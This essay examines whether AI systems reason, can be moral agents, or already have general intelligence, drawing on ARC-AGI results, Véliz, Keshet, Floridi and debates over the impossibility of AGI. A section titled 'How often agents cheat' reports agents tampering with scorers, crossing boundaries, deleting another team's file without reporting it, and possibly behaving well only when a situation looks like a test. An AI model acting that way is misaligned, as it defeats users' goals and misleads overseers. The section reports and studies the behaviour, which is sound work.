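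Without such scaffolding, the results are mixed. Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained stable on River Crossing as the puzzle grew, while the others often failed. On the Tower of Hanoi, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had collapsed by the fourth level of difficulty. Of the two famous failures, the one on River Crossing had largely gone from the best models within a year, but the one on the Tower of Hanoi remained in most of the models tested. All six models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

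### The Markov argument

Højer argues that the definitions of reasoning don't fit the computation done by transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The definitions amount to something like thinking logically and systematically to reach a conclusion.

Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, κ(· | *x*), which is a mapping from a text *x* of limited length to the probabilities of the next token. What comes next depends only on the current text. Training adjusts κ to match the text people have written, and does not require it to respect logic. Højer proposes two measures of how well it does so anyway:

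- ε is the most that the model's predictions change when somebody rewrites *x* without altering its logic, for instance by changing the names.
- δ is the shortfall when *y* follows from *x* by a rule of logic. The model should give *y* a probability of at least 1 − δ.

A perfectly logical system would have zero for both. Language models don't, as the kiwi problem shows, and nothing guarantees that they ever will. Højer concludes that the models reproduce statistical regularities that look like reasoning, and would rather call what they do "inference", a statistical term without psychological overtones.

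The Markov description is correct, but it rules out very little. Any computer with finite memory fits it, because its next state depends only on its present state and its current input. The programs that checked the proof of the four color theorem also fit it, and nobody calls them illogical. The argument therefore rests on the missing guarantee.

Human brains come with no such guarantee either. Højer cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that a rational choice should not depend on how it is worded, but they are famous for showing that people break it. In a 1981 experiment, they asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when it was described as letting 400 people die.

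People also fail at logic itself. In a task by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Few people see that they must turn over A and 7 to check the rule. Most people do solve a version with the same logic in which they check that beer drinkers are old enough to drink. In Højer's terms, people's ε is well above zero.

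If reasoning requires both measures to be zero, people don't reason. If it comes in degrees, people and language models can both have some of it, and researchers could compare them. Højer might answer that people can grasp a rule and correct themselves once somebody explains it, but researchers could test models for that ability too. The alternative is an inner-state definition, in which reasoning involves *thinking* in a sense that only a mind can satisfy. Højer leans toward this definition, writing that measuring ε and δ would show only how stable the kernel is. Under it, even a model that scored zero on both would not be reasoning, so the argument gives no prediction about what models will fail to do.

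### Intelligence as efficient learning

The French computer scientist François Chollet offered a definition that does lead to predictions. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Suppose one person reaches a level at chess after 100 games and another reaches the same level after 100,000. They are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this definition. Developers can raise a system's skill by training it on more practice data, so a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence.

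Chollet turned this into a test, now called ARC-AGI. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule, which is different for every task, and apply it to a new grid. The tasks draw only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that specialist knowledge won't help much. The organisers also keep the scored tasks private so that memorised answers won't help much.

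A second version with harder grids followed in 2025. The third, launched in March 2026, puts an agent in a small interactive world without giving it the rules or the goal. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the first two versions measured "passive fluid intelligence", while the third requires agents to adapt as they go.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
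| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's set-up | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, people could solve every environment, while models scored under 1 per cent. Anyone who took those scores as a sign of what models could never do was wrong within months. Progress was not limited to the largest companies. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of that year's open competition scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with a system that runs offline. The previous winner scored 24.03 per cent.

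The gap between the set-ups reopens the dispute about tools. A harness is the software that passes a model its observations and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The same model scored 62.7 per cent with that harness and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness. Crediting the model and harness together is more accurate, as it would be for a mathematician with a notebook. But a claim about what "the model" can do should state which harness it used.

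The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was pleased that Astra builds such models as it plays, recording for instance which control does what. That looks much more like reasoning by rules than like matching a familiar puzzle. He called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and thought the key question was how robust the ability is.

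### Why there is always another version

Chollet's 2019 definition gives a good reason for replacing the test whenever machines pass it, even though doing so can look like the AI effect. A test measures how well a system copes with the unfamiliar only while the test itself is unfamiliar. Once developers can train a system on thousands of similar grids, a high score may reflect that training. The results for o3 illustrate this. In December 2024 an early version scored 75.7 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. Five months later, o3 scored only 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 goes further by requiring the system to work out what the task is, which the grid puzzles had always made clear.

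Chollet's definition of intelligence is also hard to apply from scores alone. ARC Prize plots each system's score against its cost per task, which shows how efficiently the system uses its skills. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, and to measure that, an outsider would need to know how much the developer had trained it on similar tasks. A score of 100 per cent therefore shows a great deal of skill in new environments, but not how intelligent the system is in Chollet's sense.

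Unlike most people in this debate, Chollet has said what would change his mind. He wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived once it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is demanding, because a single such task keeps the question open, but anyone can try to make one. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users were already pointing out GPT-6.2 Astra's faults in the week it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

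## Morality: whether a machine without feelings can be a moral agent

A system can reason well and still behave badly, as clever people sometimes do. Turing's list of things people said machines could never do included being kind and telling right from wrong. Philosophers now usually ask whether a machine could be a moral agent, meaning something that can act rightly or wrongly and deserve praise or blame for it. People can be moral agents, unlike hurricanes, which cause harm but don't deserve blame for it.

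### Four meanings of "moral"

Suppose a customer accidentally pays a shop assistant twice. Calling the assistant moral could mean any of these things:

1. **Behaving acceptably.** The assistant gives the extra money back.
2. **Judging well.** The assistant can work out what ought to be done in unfamiliar cases, and explain why.
3. **Acting for moral reasons.** The assistant returns the money because it belongs to the customer, and would do so even without a camera watching.
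4. **Being answerable.** If the assistant keeps the money, the customer can fairly demand an explanation and blame the assistant.

Behaving acceptably and judging well are performance definitions of moral agency. Acting for moral reasons is a process definition, unless a reason counts only when the agent feels moved by it, which would make it an inner-state definition. Being answerable for one's actions concerns how other people may treat the agent, and philosophers disagree about which abilities it requires.

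Being a moral agent is different from being owed moral concern. Philosophers call anything that others can wrong a "moral patient". A bear that steals food from campers deserves no blame, but most people think it would be wrong to torment the bear. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, suggest that a future machine might be a limited moral agent that is owed no moral concern because it is not conscious. They don't think current systems are close to being moral agents. In their view, even a bacterium has a kind of agency that language models lack, because it pursues its own survival rather than an objective that somebody else chose.

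### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that nothing can be a moral agent unless it can feel. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise, all without pleasure, pain or guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms are partial, real-life versions of such creatures, since they already help to decide who gets a job and who goes to jail. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

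1. Moral agency requires autonomy and accountability.
2. Autonomy requires choosing one's own aims in response to reasons, and accountability requires recognising the moral claims of others.
3. Both require moral understanding, such as knowing what it means to hurt somebody.
4. Moral understanding requires experience of pleasure and pain.
5. Algorithms have no such experience.
6. So algorithms are not moral agents.

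Engineers call a machine autonomous if it runs without human help, a standard that a tornado also meets. Véliz requires that the machine be able to respond to reasons. A robot might offer to carry somebody's heavy shopping, but Véliz holds that the weight of the bags is only an instruction for the robot rather than a reason, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no wish to relieve them.

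Véliz admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, any more than she can prove it of rocks. She also allows that robots might one day have values of their own, though this would be because they could feel, not because they could compute. The fourth step is the disputed one. Good behaviour cannot count against it because it defines understanding by inner states, and by that definition a moral zombie doesn't understand even if it behaves perfectly.

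But Véliz also makes claims about behaviour. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that an algorithm cannot question its objective. Her example is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. It cannot decide that this is wrong and quit. She was right about that software, but a language model asked to write such advertisements may refuse and explain why, and a user can sometimes change its answer with a good argument. Véliz could reply that the argument is still not a reason *for the model*. Then "it cannot be persuaded" means that the model does not feel the pull of an argument, and the claim no longer predicts what the model will do.

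Véliz also doubts that algorithms will ever replicate human moral judgement, because she thinks nobody can reduce morality to rules. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer, and then have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and there would always be another exception to add. Like Dreyfus's regress, this is a good objection to hand-written rules, but it doesn't directly apply to a language model, which can learn from text that vaccinating a crying child is fine. Her broader worry, that a machine will pursue a substitute for good conduct, does apply to trained systems, because developers train them on scores that only approximate what people want.

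### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied a similar idea to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* explains their view that deploying such weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as humans do, because a machine cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death.

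Purves and his colleagues compared an autonomous weapon to a soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does it out of racial hatred. Many people would object to sending him, even if a decent soldier would have killed exactly the same people. But Purves and his colleagues allowed that this objection could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

This argument is meant to apply even to a machine that behaves and judges well, so no test of accuracy could refute it. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that the comparison should be with real armies, whose soldiers will probably, but not certainly, act for the right reasons, whereas the weapon cannot act for the wrong ones. This is a fair point about soldiers who act from hatred or revenge, but using the weapon may not remove bad motives from the killing, since whoever decides to send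 it may do so out of hatred.

### Sampling and choosing

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) makes the argument about language models. Keshet holds that an agent is responsible only if its actions express commitments. For example, someone who promises to help a friend move house understands the promise as their own and can later admit to having broken it. According to Keshet, making a commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself (Searle's intrinsic intentionality) and the ability to regard actions as one's own. A language model usually samples its tokens at random, so the same prompt may produce different answers, but Keshet argues that the model does not choose between them.

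Keshet is right that randomness is not free will, because a person who decided everything by rolling dice would not be freer than anyone else. But randomness matters less to the argument than the title suggests. A developer can switch it off by making the model always take the most probable token, and Keshet would still deny that the model chooses. Describing a model as a probability calculation also doesn't rule out choice at a higher level. Someone could describe a person's decision as signals between neurons without showing that the person made no decision.

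Keshet also describes training as learning to predict human text, with sampling used only after training. That leaves out reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored answers. The paper's account of why the model lacks commitments is therefore incomplete, though this doesn't show that the model has them.

In one of Keshet's examples, a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. A researcher could test this by showing a model both answers, asking it to resolve the conflict, and checking whether it sticks to the resolution in later cases. If it did, Keshet could still say that it was only simulating commitment, and the remaining disagreement would be about intrinsic intentionality.

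### Definitions that do not require feelings

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed a definition that does without feelings, free will and mental states. An agent must meet three conditions:

- Interactivity: it changes its state in response to its surroundings.
- Autonomy: it can also change its state without an outside stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

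Whether something meets the criteria for agency depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider. The observer then sets a moral threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

By this definition, a spam filter that learns from corrections and sorts the inbox overnight could be an agent. If the threshold is that it never deletes a message from a hospital, one deletion makes it evil. The same rule would make nearly every adult evil because of a single harmful lie. The rule is a usable way to specify what software must not do, but "evil" here keeps little of its ordinary meaning. Floridi and Sanders separated moral agency from responsibility, so an agent could be the source of a wrong without being to blame for it. Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent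 already involves holding it responsible. Neither side would punish the spam filter, so they disagree mainly about what "moral agent" means.

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, offers ten criteria for deciding whether a language model is fit for morally sensitive work. They include matching widely accepted moral standards, noticing what matters in a given situation, holding up under attack, accepting correction, and giving reasons that people can assess. Brophy imagines a self-driving public bus that must meet them. But the paper assumes that language models only simulate moral agents, and aren't moral agents themselves, so it doesn't contradict Véliz. She could accept every criterion as a safety requirement for the bus.

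*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) offers a more direct challenge, arguing that something without experiences could meet the demanding traditional standards for moral agency. The four abilities it considers include acting intentionally, having moral concepts, and responding to moral reasons. A traveller who packs a passport for Zurich acts intentionally on the belief that Switzerland is a country, and that belief doesn't feel like anything. An agent that had never felt pain could still have moral concepts, because it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes what they do, and that causing it is bad. It could also respond to moral reasons by treating somebody's pain as counting against an action and changing its plan.

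The remaining ability is moral understanding. Semler borrows a list from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving such an explanation in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. An examiner could test all of these.

Véliz thinks people can sympathise with a pain they have never felt, such as labour, but only because they have felt some pain. Semler doubts that a little experience extends so far. Having been sad does not show a person what depression is like, and people know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although they cannot imagine its suffering. These examples weaken Véliz's fourth step without refuting it, because everyone in them has felt something. Semler concedes this and accepts that the case for an agent with no experience at all is partly speculative.

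### A man without empathy, and a company

A man who feels no empathy or guilt could still follow moral rules. He might return a wallet he finds because he accepts that it belongs to somebody else. He would be behaving acceptably and judging well, and his reason would seem to be a moral one. If he kept the wallet, most people would blame him.

Véliz concludes that psychopaths, who can report what others think is right but lack remorse, are not full moral agents. This is consistent with her view that the ability to feel pleasure and pain is necessary for moral agency, because she does not claim that it is enough. She adds that moral emotions may be necessary too. Semler suggests that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, or that their difficulty may come from poor self-control.

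The man with the wallet is a harder case for Véliz than the psychopath who breaks the rules. He can feel pain, so he doesn't contradict her conclusion, but his pain plays no obvious part in his decision. If he is a moral agent, then moral agency doesn't require moral emotions, and Véliz loses one of her main explanations of why feelings matter. If he isn't, people would be wrong to blame him for keeping the wallet.

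Companies support the idea that something can be answerable without feeling anything. A bank has no feelings of its own, yet people blame it for cheating customers, and they don't just mean a particular employee. A harmful policy may result from many small decisions, none of which was seriously wrong. But a bank consists of people who do have feelings, and they may supply the understanding that the bank lacks. Testing which explanation is right would require a company in which software made every decision. Many people would probably blame its owners, which suggests that the human members matter more than talk of corporate responsibility usually implies.

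### Experiments on moral judgement

Whether machines can judge well is easier to investigate. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) ran a "modified moral Turing test" with a representative sample of 299 American adults. Participants read pairs of short passages, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4, explaining whether and why an act was wrong. They rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness, though they did not know at the time that GPT-4 had written any of them.

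The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked people to identify it. People guessed correctly more often than chance, so GPT-4 failed the part of the test that most resembles Turing's game. The researchers suggested that people may have recognized its answers because they seemed better than the human ones. Turing had expected that a machine would need to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid being identified in this way.

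Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". They used 50 dilemmas from the column and asked 900 Americans to rate the advice. On average, people found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

The prediction that a machine could not give moral advice people respect was therefore wrong by 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. But people's approval doesn't make the advice right, and a fluent style may raise the ratings. Ratings of single answers would also miss some errors that models of that period made. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice.

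In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them based on morally relevant considerations). They describe three obstacles to measuring competence: a model may imitate moral reasoning it has read, many considerations can bear on a single case, and people in different cultures reasonably disagree about the answers.

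They recommend tests designed to expose imitation. For example, a researcher might describe a man who donates sperm so that his infertile son and the son's wife can have a child. A model that relies on surface resemblance may mistake this for incest and condemn it. Researchers can also change details that should matter, and others that should not, and see which ones affect the answer. Such tests let them gather evidence about whether a model acts for moral reasons in the process sense without first deciding whether it feels anything.

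### How often agents cheat

A person or machine that gives good advice may still behave badly. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

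Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent. If Véliz is right that algorithms feel nothing, a lack of feeling cannot explain why one model cheated nearly 80 times as often as another. Training and design must account for most of the difference. The high rates support her worry about substitutes, because an agent that fools the scorer is pursuing the score instead of the task.

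This measures only behaviour. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside a task's scope or breaks the rules. The institute did not instruct any model to cheat. It treats its rates as minimum estimates because the automated monitor that checked the records may have missed some cases.

A low rate shows that an agent seldom cheats in the situations tested, but not why. It might be following the user's wishes, or it might have learnt to behave well when a situation looks like a test. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) claims in its headline that cheating on minor tasks is a sign of worse trouble where more is at stake. That is plausible, but 25 scenarios can't establish it. Researchers would have to compare the same models on minor and serious tasks.

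### Who is liable?

People can settle many practical questions about machines without settling all the others.

| Practical question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Should a clinic let the system advise patients? | How well it behaves and judges |
| Will it behave well in a situation nobody has tested? | Partly on which considerations guide its behaviour |
| Does it deserve blame or punishment? | Whether it is answerable |
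| Would deleting it wrong it? | Whether it is owed moral concern |
| Who must pay for harm it causes? | The legal duties of its makers, owners and users |

Véliz thinks that punishing a robot would be theatre, since locking it in a cell is no punishment if it doesn't value freedom. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so engineers have reason to build ones that can interpret and respond to blame. These views are compatible if "punishment" means deserved suffering in Véliz's argument and a signal that improves behaviour in the Gradient article. Turing's child machine learnt from punishment in the second sense.

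Véliz's main practical concern is that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people behind them escape responsibility. Keshet agrees that responsibility belongs to designers, deployers, users and institutions. Some philosophers have worried about the opposite problem, which they call a "responsibility gap". In their example, an autonomous weapon kills a civilian, and it would be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine.

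The law can require somebody to pay for harm a machine causes without deciding who, if anyone, deserves moral blame. Under product liability rules, a manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product even if it was not careless, and the European Union's 2024 product liability directive counts software, including AI, as a product. In the same year, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this.

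*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but whose objectives and limits come from people. The term suits the chatbot and makes it natural to hold the airline liable, but the airline could be liable even if the chatbot were a full moral agent. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees do at work, even though those employees are moral agents.

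## General intelligence: arguments that it is impossible and that it has arrived

Creativity, reasoning and moral judgement are individual abilities, and an AGI would need most of them at once. In 2023 the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith published a book arguing that nobody can ever build one. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues published what they called a formal proof that learning from data could not produce one in any realistic amount of time. In February 2026 four academics wrote in *Nature* that AGI was already here. Machines improved a good deal in those three years, but that doesn't explain the conflict, because the earlier arguments were also about future machines. Either somebody was wrong or the writers meant different things by "AGI".

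### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The argument of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, as reconstructed by Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, runs roughly like this:

1. AI applies mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which takes a mathematical model that can predict what the system will do.
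4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine as intelligent as a person, let alone a more intelligent one.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if, among other things, it is non-ergodic and non-Markovian. A clock is only complicated, because it follows strict rules and an engineer can predict it almost exactly. Non-ergodic means that averaging over many observations loses information that matters. A thousand overheard marriage proposals, unlike a thousand rolls of a die, give little idea of what to expect next. Non-Markovian means that behaviour depends on more than the last step or two, as when a remark at dinner refers to a quarrel ten years ago. They think language has both properties, and that there is no distribution from which anyone could sample adequate training material.

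Landgrebe and Smith also held that mastery of language is necessary and sufficient for AGI, so their argument implies that no machine will master language. Language models now converse fluently after training on the kind of sample the pair thought inadequate, and these models base each token on thousands of earlier ones, not just the last one or two. Landgrebe and Smith could deny that this is mastery, but they would then have to say what a machine must do to show it.

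Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also teaches, objects to most of their definitions. He takes AI to be the study of how much of cognition is computable, which does not require copying a brain. He also distinguishes emulation from simulation. Two programs might sort the same list of names, one by swapping neighbours and the other by inserting each name into place. They simulate each other because their results match, but emulation would also require the same steps. Rapaport argues that there is no generic human brain to emulate, and that most AI researchers want only a simulation whose ability falls somewhere within the human range.

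Landgrebe and Smith also set a very high standard for AGI. They write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable. Rapaport suggests asking instead whether self-driving cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

The fourth step is nearly true by definition, since Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable predictions. The argument therefore depends on the second step, where they would have to show that the brain, or at least cognition, is complex in this demanding sense. Rapaport points out that the textbook they cite on complex systems calls such systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody will ever understand them.

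The word "model" is also ambiguous, since modelling a system can mean predicting what it will do or producing behaviour like it. A weather model cannot predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but it can produce a realistic year of Parisian weather. Landgrebe and Smith give reasons to doubt that anyone can predict a particular person's behaviour in detail. To conclude that AGI is impossible, they need to show that machines cannot even produce behaviour of the same general kind, a much easier task.

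Finally, Rapaport objects to their word "never". They say that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any *known* type of mathematical model, which doesn't rule out types that nobody has thought of. He also doubts that their survey of known methods is complete, because they list three kinds of logic that computers can handle and he easily names three more.

### A proof about learning

Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, argued that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that cognition is not computable, and that no such argument had won general acceptance. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accepted for the sake of argument that cognition is computable, but claimed that finding the right program by learning would take far too long.

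They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who collects examples of what people do in various situations and tries to train a program to behave in the same way. They make Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's:

- **The learner.** Ingenia may use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the length of a situation's description. The program has to fit within a size limit, and Ingenia knows that a suitable program exists.
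- **The data.** Ingenia can keep sampling pairs of a situation and a human behaviour, with no errors, noise or bias.
- **The accuracy.** The program has to do only slightly better than chance, and the method doesn't have to work every time.

In symbols, the program *A* must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ contains those a person might show in *s*. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of *n*. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours, five of them human-like. A random choice scores 5 per cent. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², Ingenia's program passes with 5.01 per cent.

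Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰.

Their proof turns a fast learner into a fast solution to a problem that computer scientists already knew to be hard. Somebody receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a small, efficient program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method. Anyone could run it on the labelled strings a number of times, test the resulting programs on fresh strings, and see whether the best one beat the coin. That would solve the hard problem quickly, so Ingenia's method cannot exist. (As usual in this field,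 the result depends on assumptions that nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved, such as that P ≠ NP.)

Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even one coherent part of it, such as language. They called such systems decoys.

### One letter with two meanings

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues mistakenly use the letter *D* for two different things. When they describe Ingenia's task, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well and still be useless on arbitrary strings of bits, in which case it would not help with the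 hard problem and there would be no contradiction.

This is equivocation in mathematical notation rather than English. The proof shows that no fast method can learn *every* pattern that a small program could produce, which computer scientists already accepted. Finding the shortest delivery route is also intractable in general, but it is easy if all the customers live along one road.

Guerzhoy shows the gap by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. The same steps would then prove that no program can feasibly learn to label those photographs, though neural networks have done so since 2012. They would also prove that no program can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

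Van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that these still include a great deal that people never do. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so that the output looks random. It is easy to compute but practically impossible to learn from examples. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that, and human chess moves, for instance, at least follow the rules of chess.

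One could try to repair the proof by noting that people can compute a hash function with pen and paper. Guerzhoy answers that their working might then be in the data, which would make learning easier. If the working is left out, the task becomes unnatural, like guessing messages in a secret code without the key, and an ordinary person couldn't learn to do that from examples either. A sound proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and allow for learners whose built-in tendencies suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved such learning infeasible.

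Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds that a physical process has already produced creatures that use language. If this were intractable for any physical process, their appearance on Earth would have been an almost unbelievable fluke, unless P = NP. This is a good reply to the claim that no method could feasibly produce human-level machines. It is a weaker reply to a claim about learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution had no such examples.

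Van Rooij and colleagues also had an answer for readers who found existing AI impressive. They wrote that AI systems seem human-like in loose tests but not in stricter ones, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. That makes it hard for any test result to count against their argument. But they also said that existing systems fail even the low standard in the theorem, and that claim can be checked. A person's next word, given what they have written so far, is a behaviour in a situation. Language models pick a word that a person might have written far more often than a random choice from the dictionary would. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem is about what happens as situations grow without limit, but then it doesn't show that a system must fail in situations of the length people actually face.

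### "The evidence is clear"

The *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* is by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require enough breadth (abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance in each). According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that there are clear enough cases to judge by, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

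Johnson, describing the article for the University of California, lists what they do not require: perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like design or superhuman ability. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for a person 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did real people.
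- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues judged that the best language models had reached the first two levels, and argued that nobody requires a person to reach the third. Theirs is a performance definition because they infer intelligence from behaviour, as people do with one another.

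Readers of Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, found two weak points. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised an old counterexample, a giant table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. The table would give all the right answers, but nobody would call it intelligent. The example shows that giving good answers is not the same as being intelligent. It is a weaker reason to doubt language models, which must use a far more compact method. A table covering every sequence of just 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about 10⁹⁴ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

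Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence seems to change. They define it by what humans can do, but they answer critics who say that it requires a body by calling this an anthropocentric bias and mentioning Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Whether a language model's inability to tie a shoelace counts against it depends on whether that is a "cognitive" task, a term they don't define. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about their article, makes the related complaint that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". It concludes that the answer to the question in the article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

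### Does the definition beg the question?

The philosopher Edward Feser answered the same *Nature* article in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report. He argues that the article's definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are just those that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because a mere imitation of intelligence would satisfy it. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal cannot use that definition to prove that he hasn't found pyrite. Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He regards mathematics and language as results of intelligence, not as intelligence itself.

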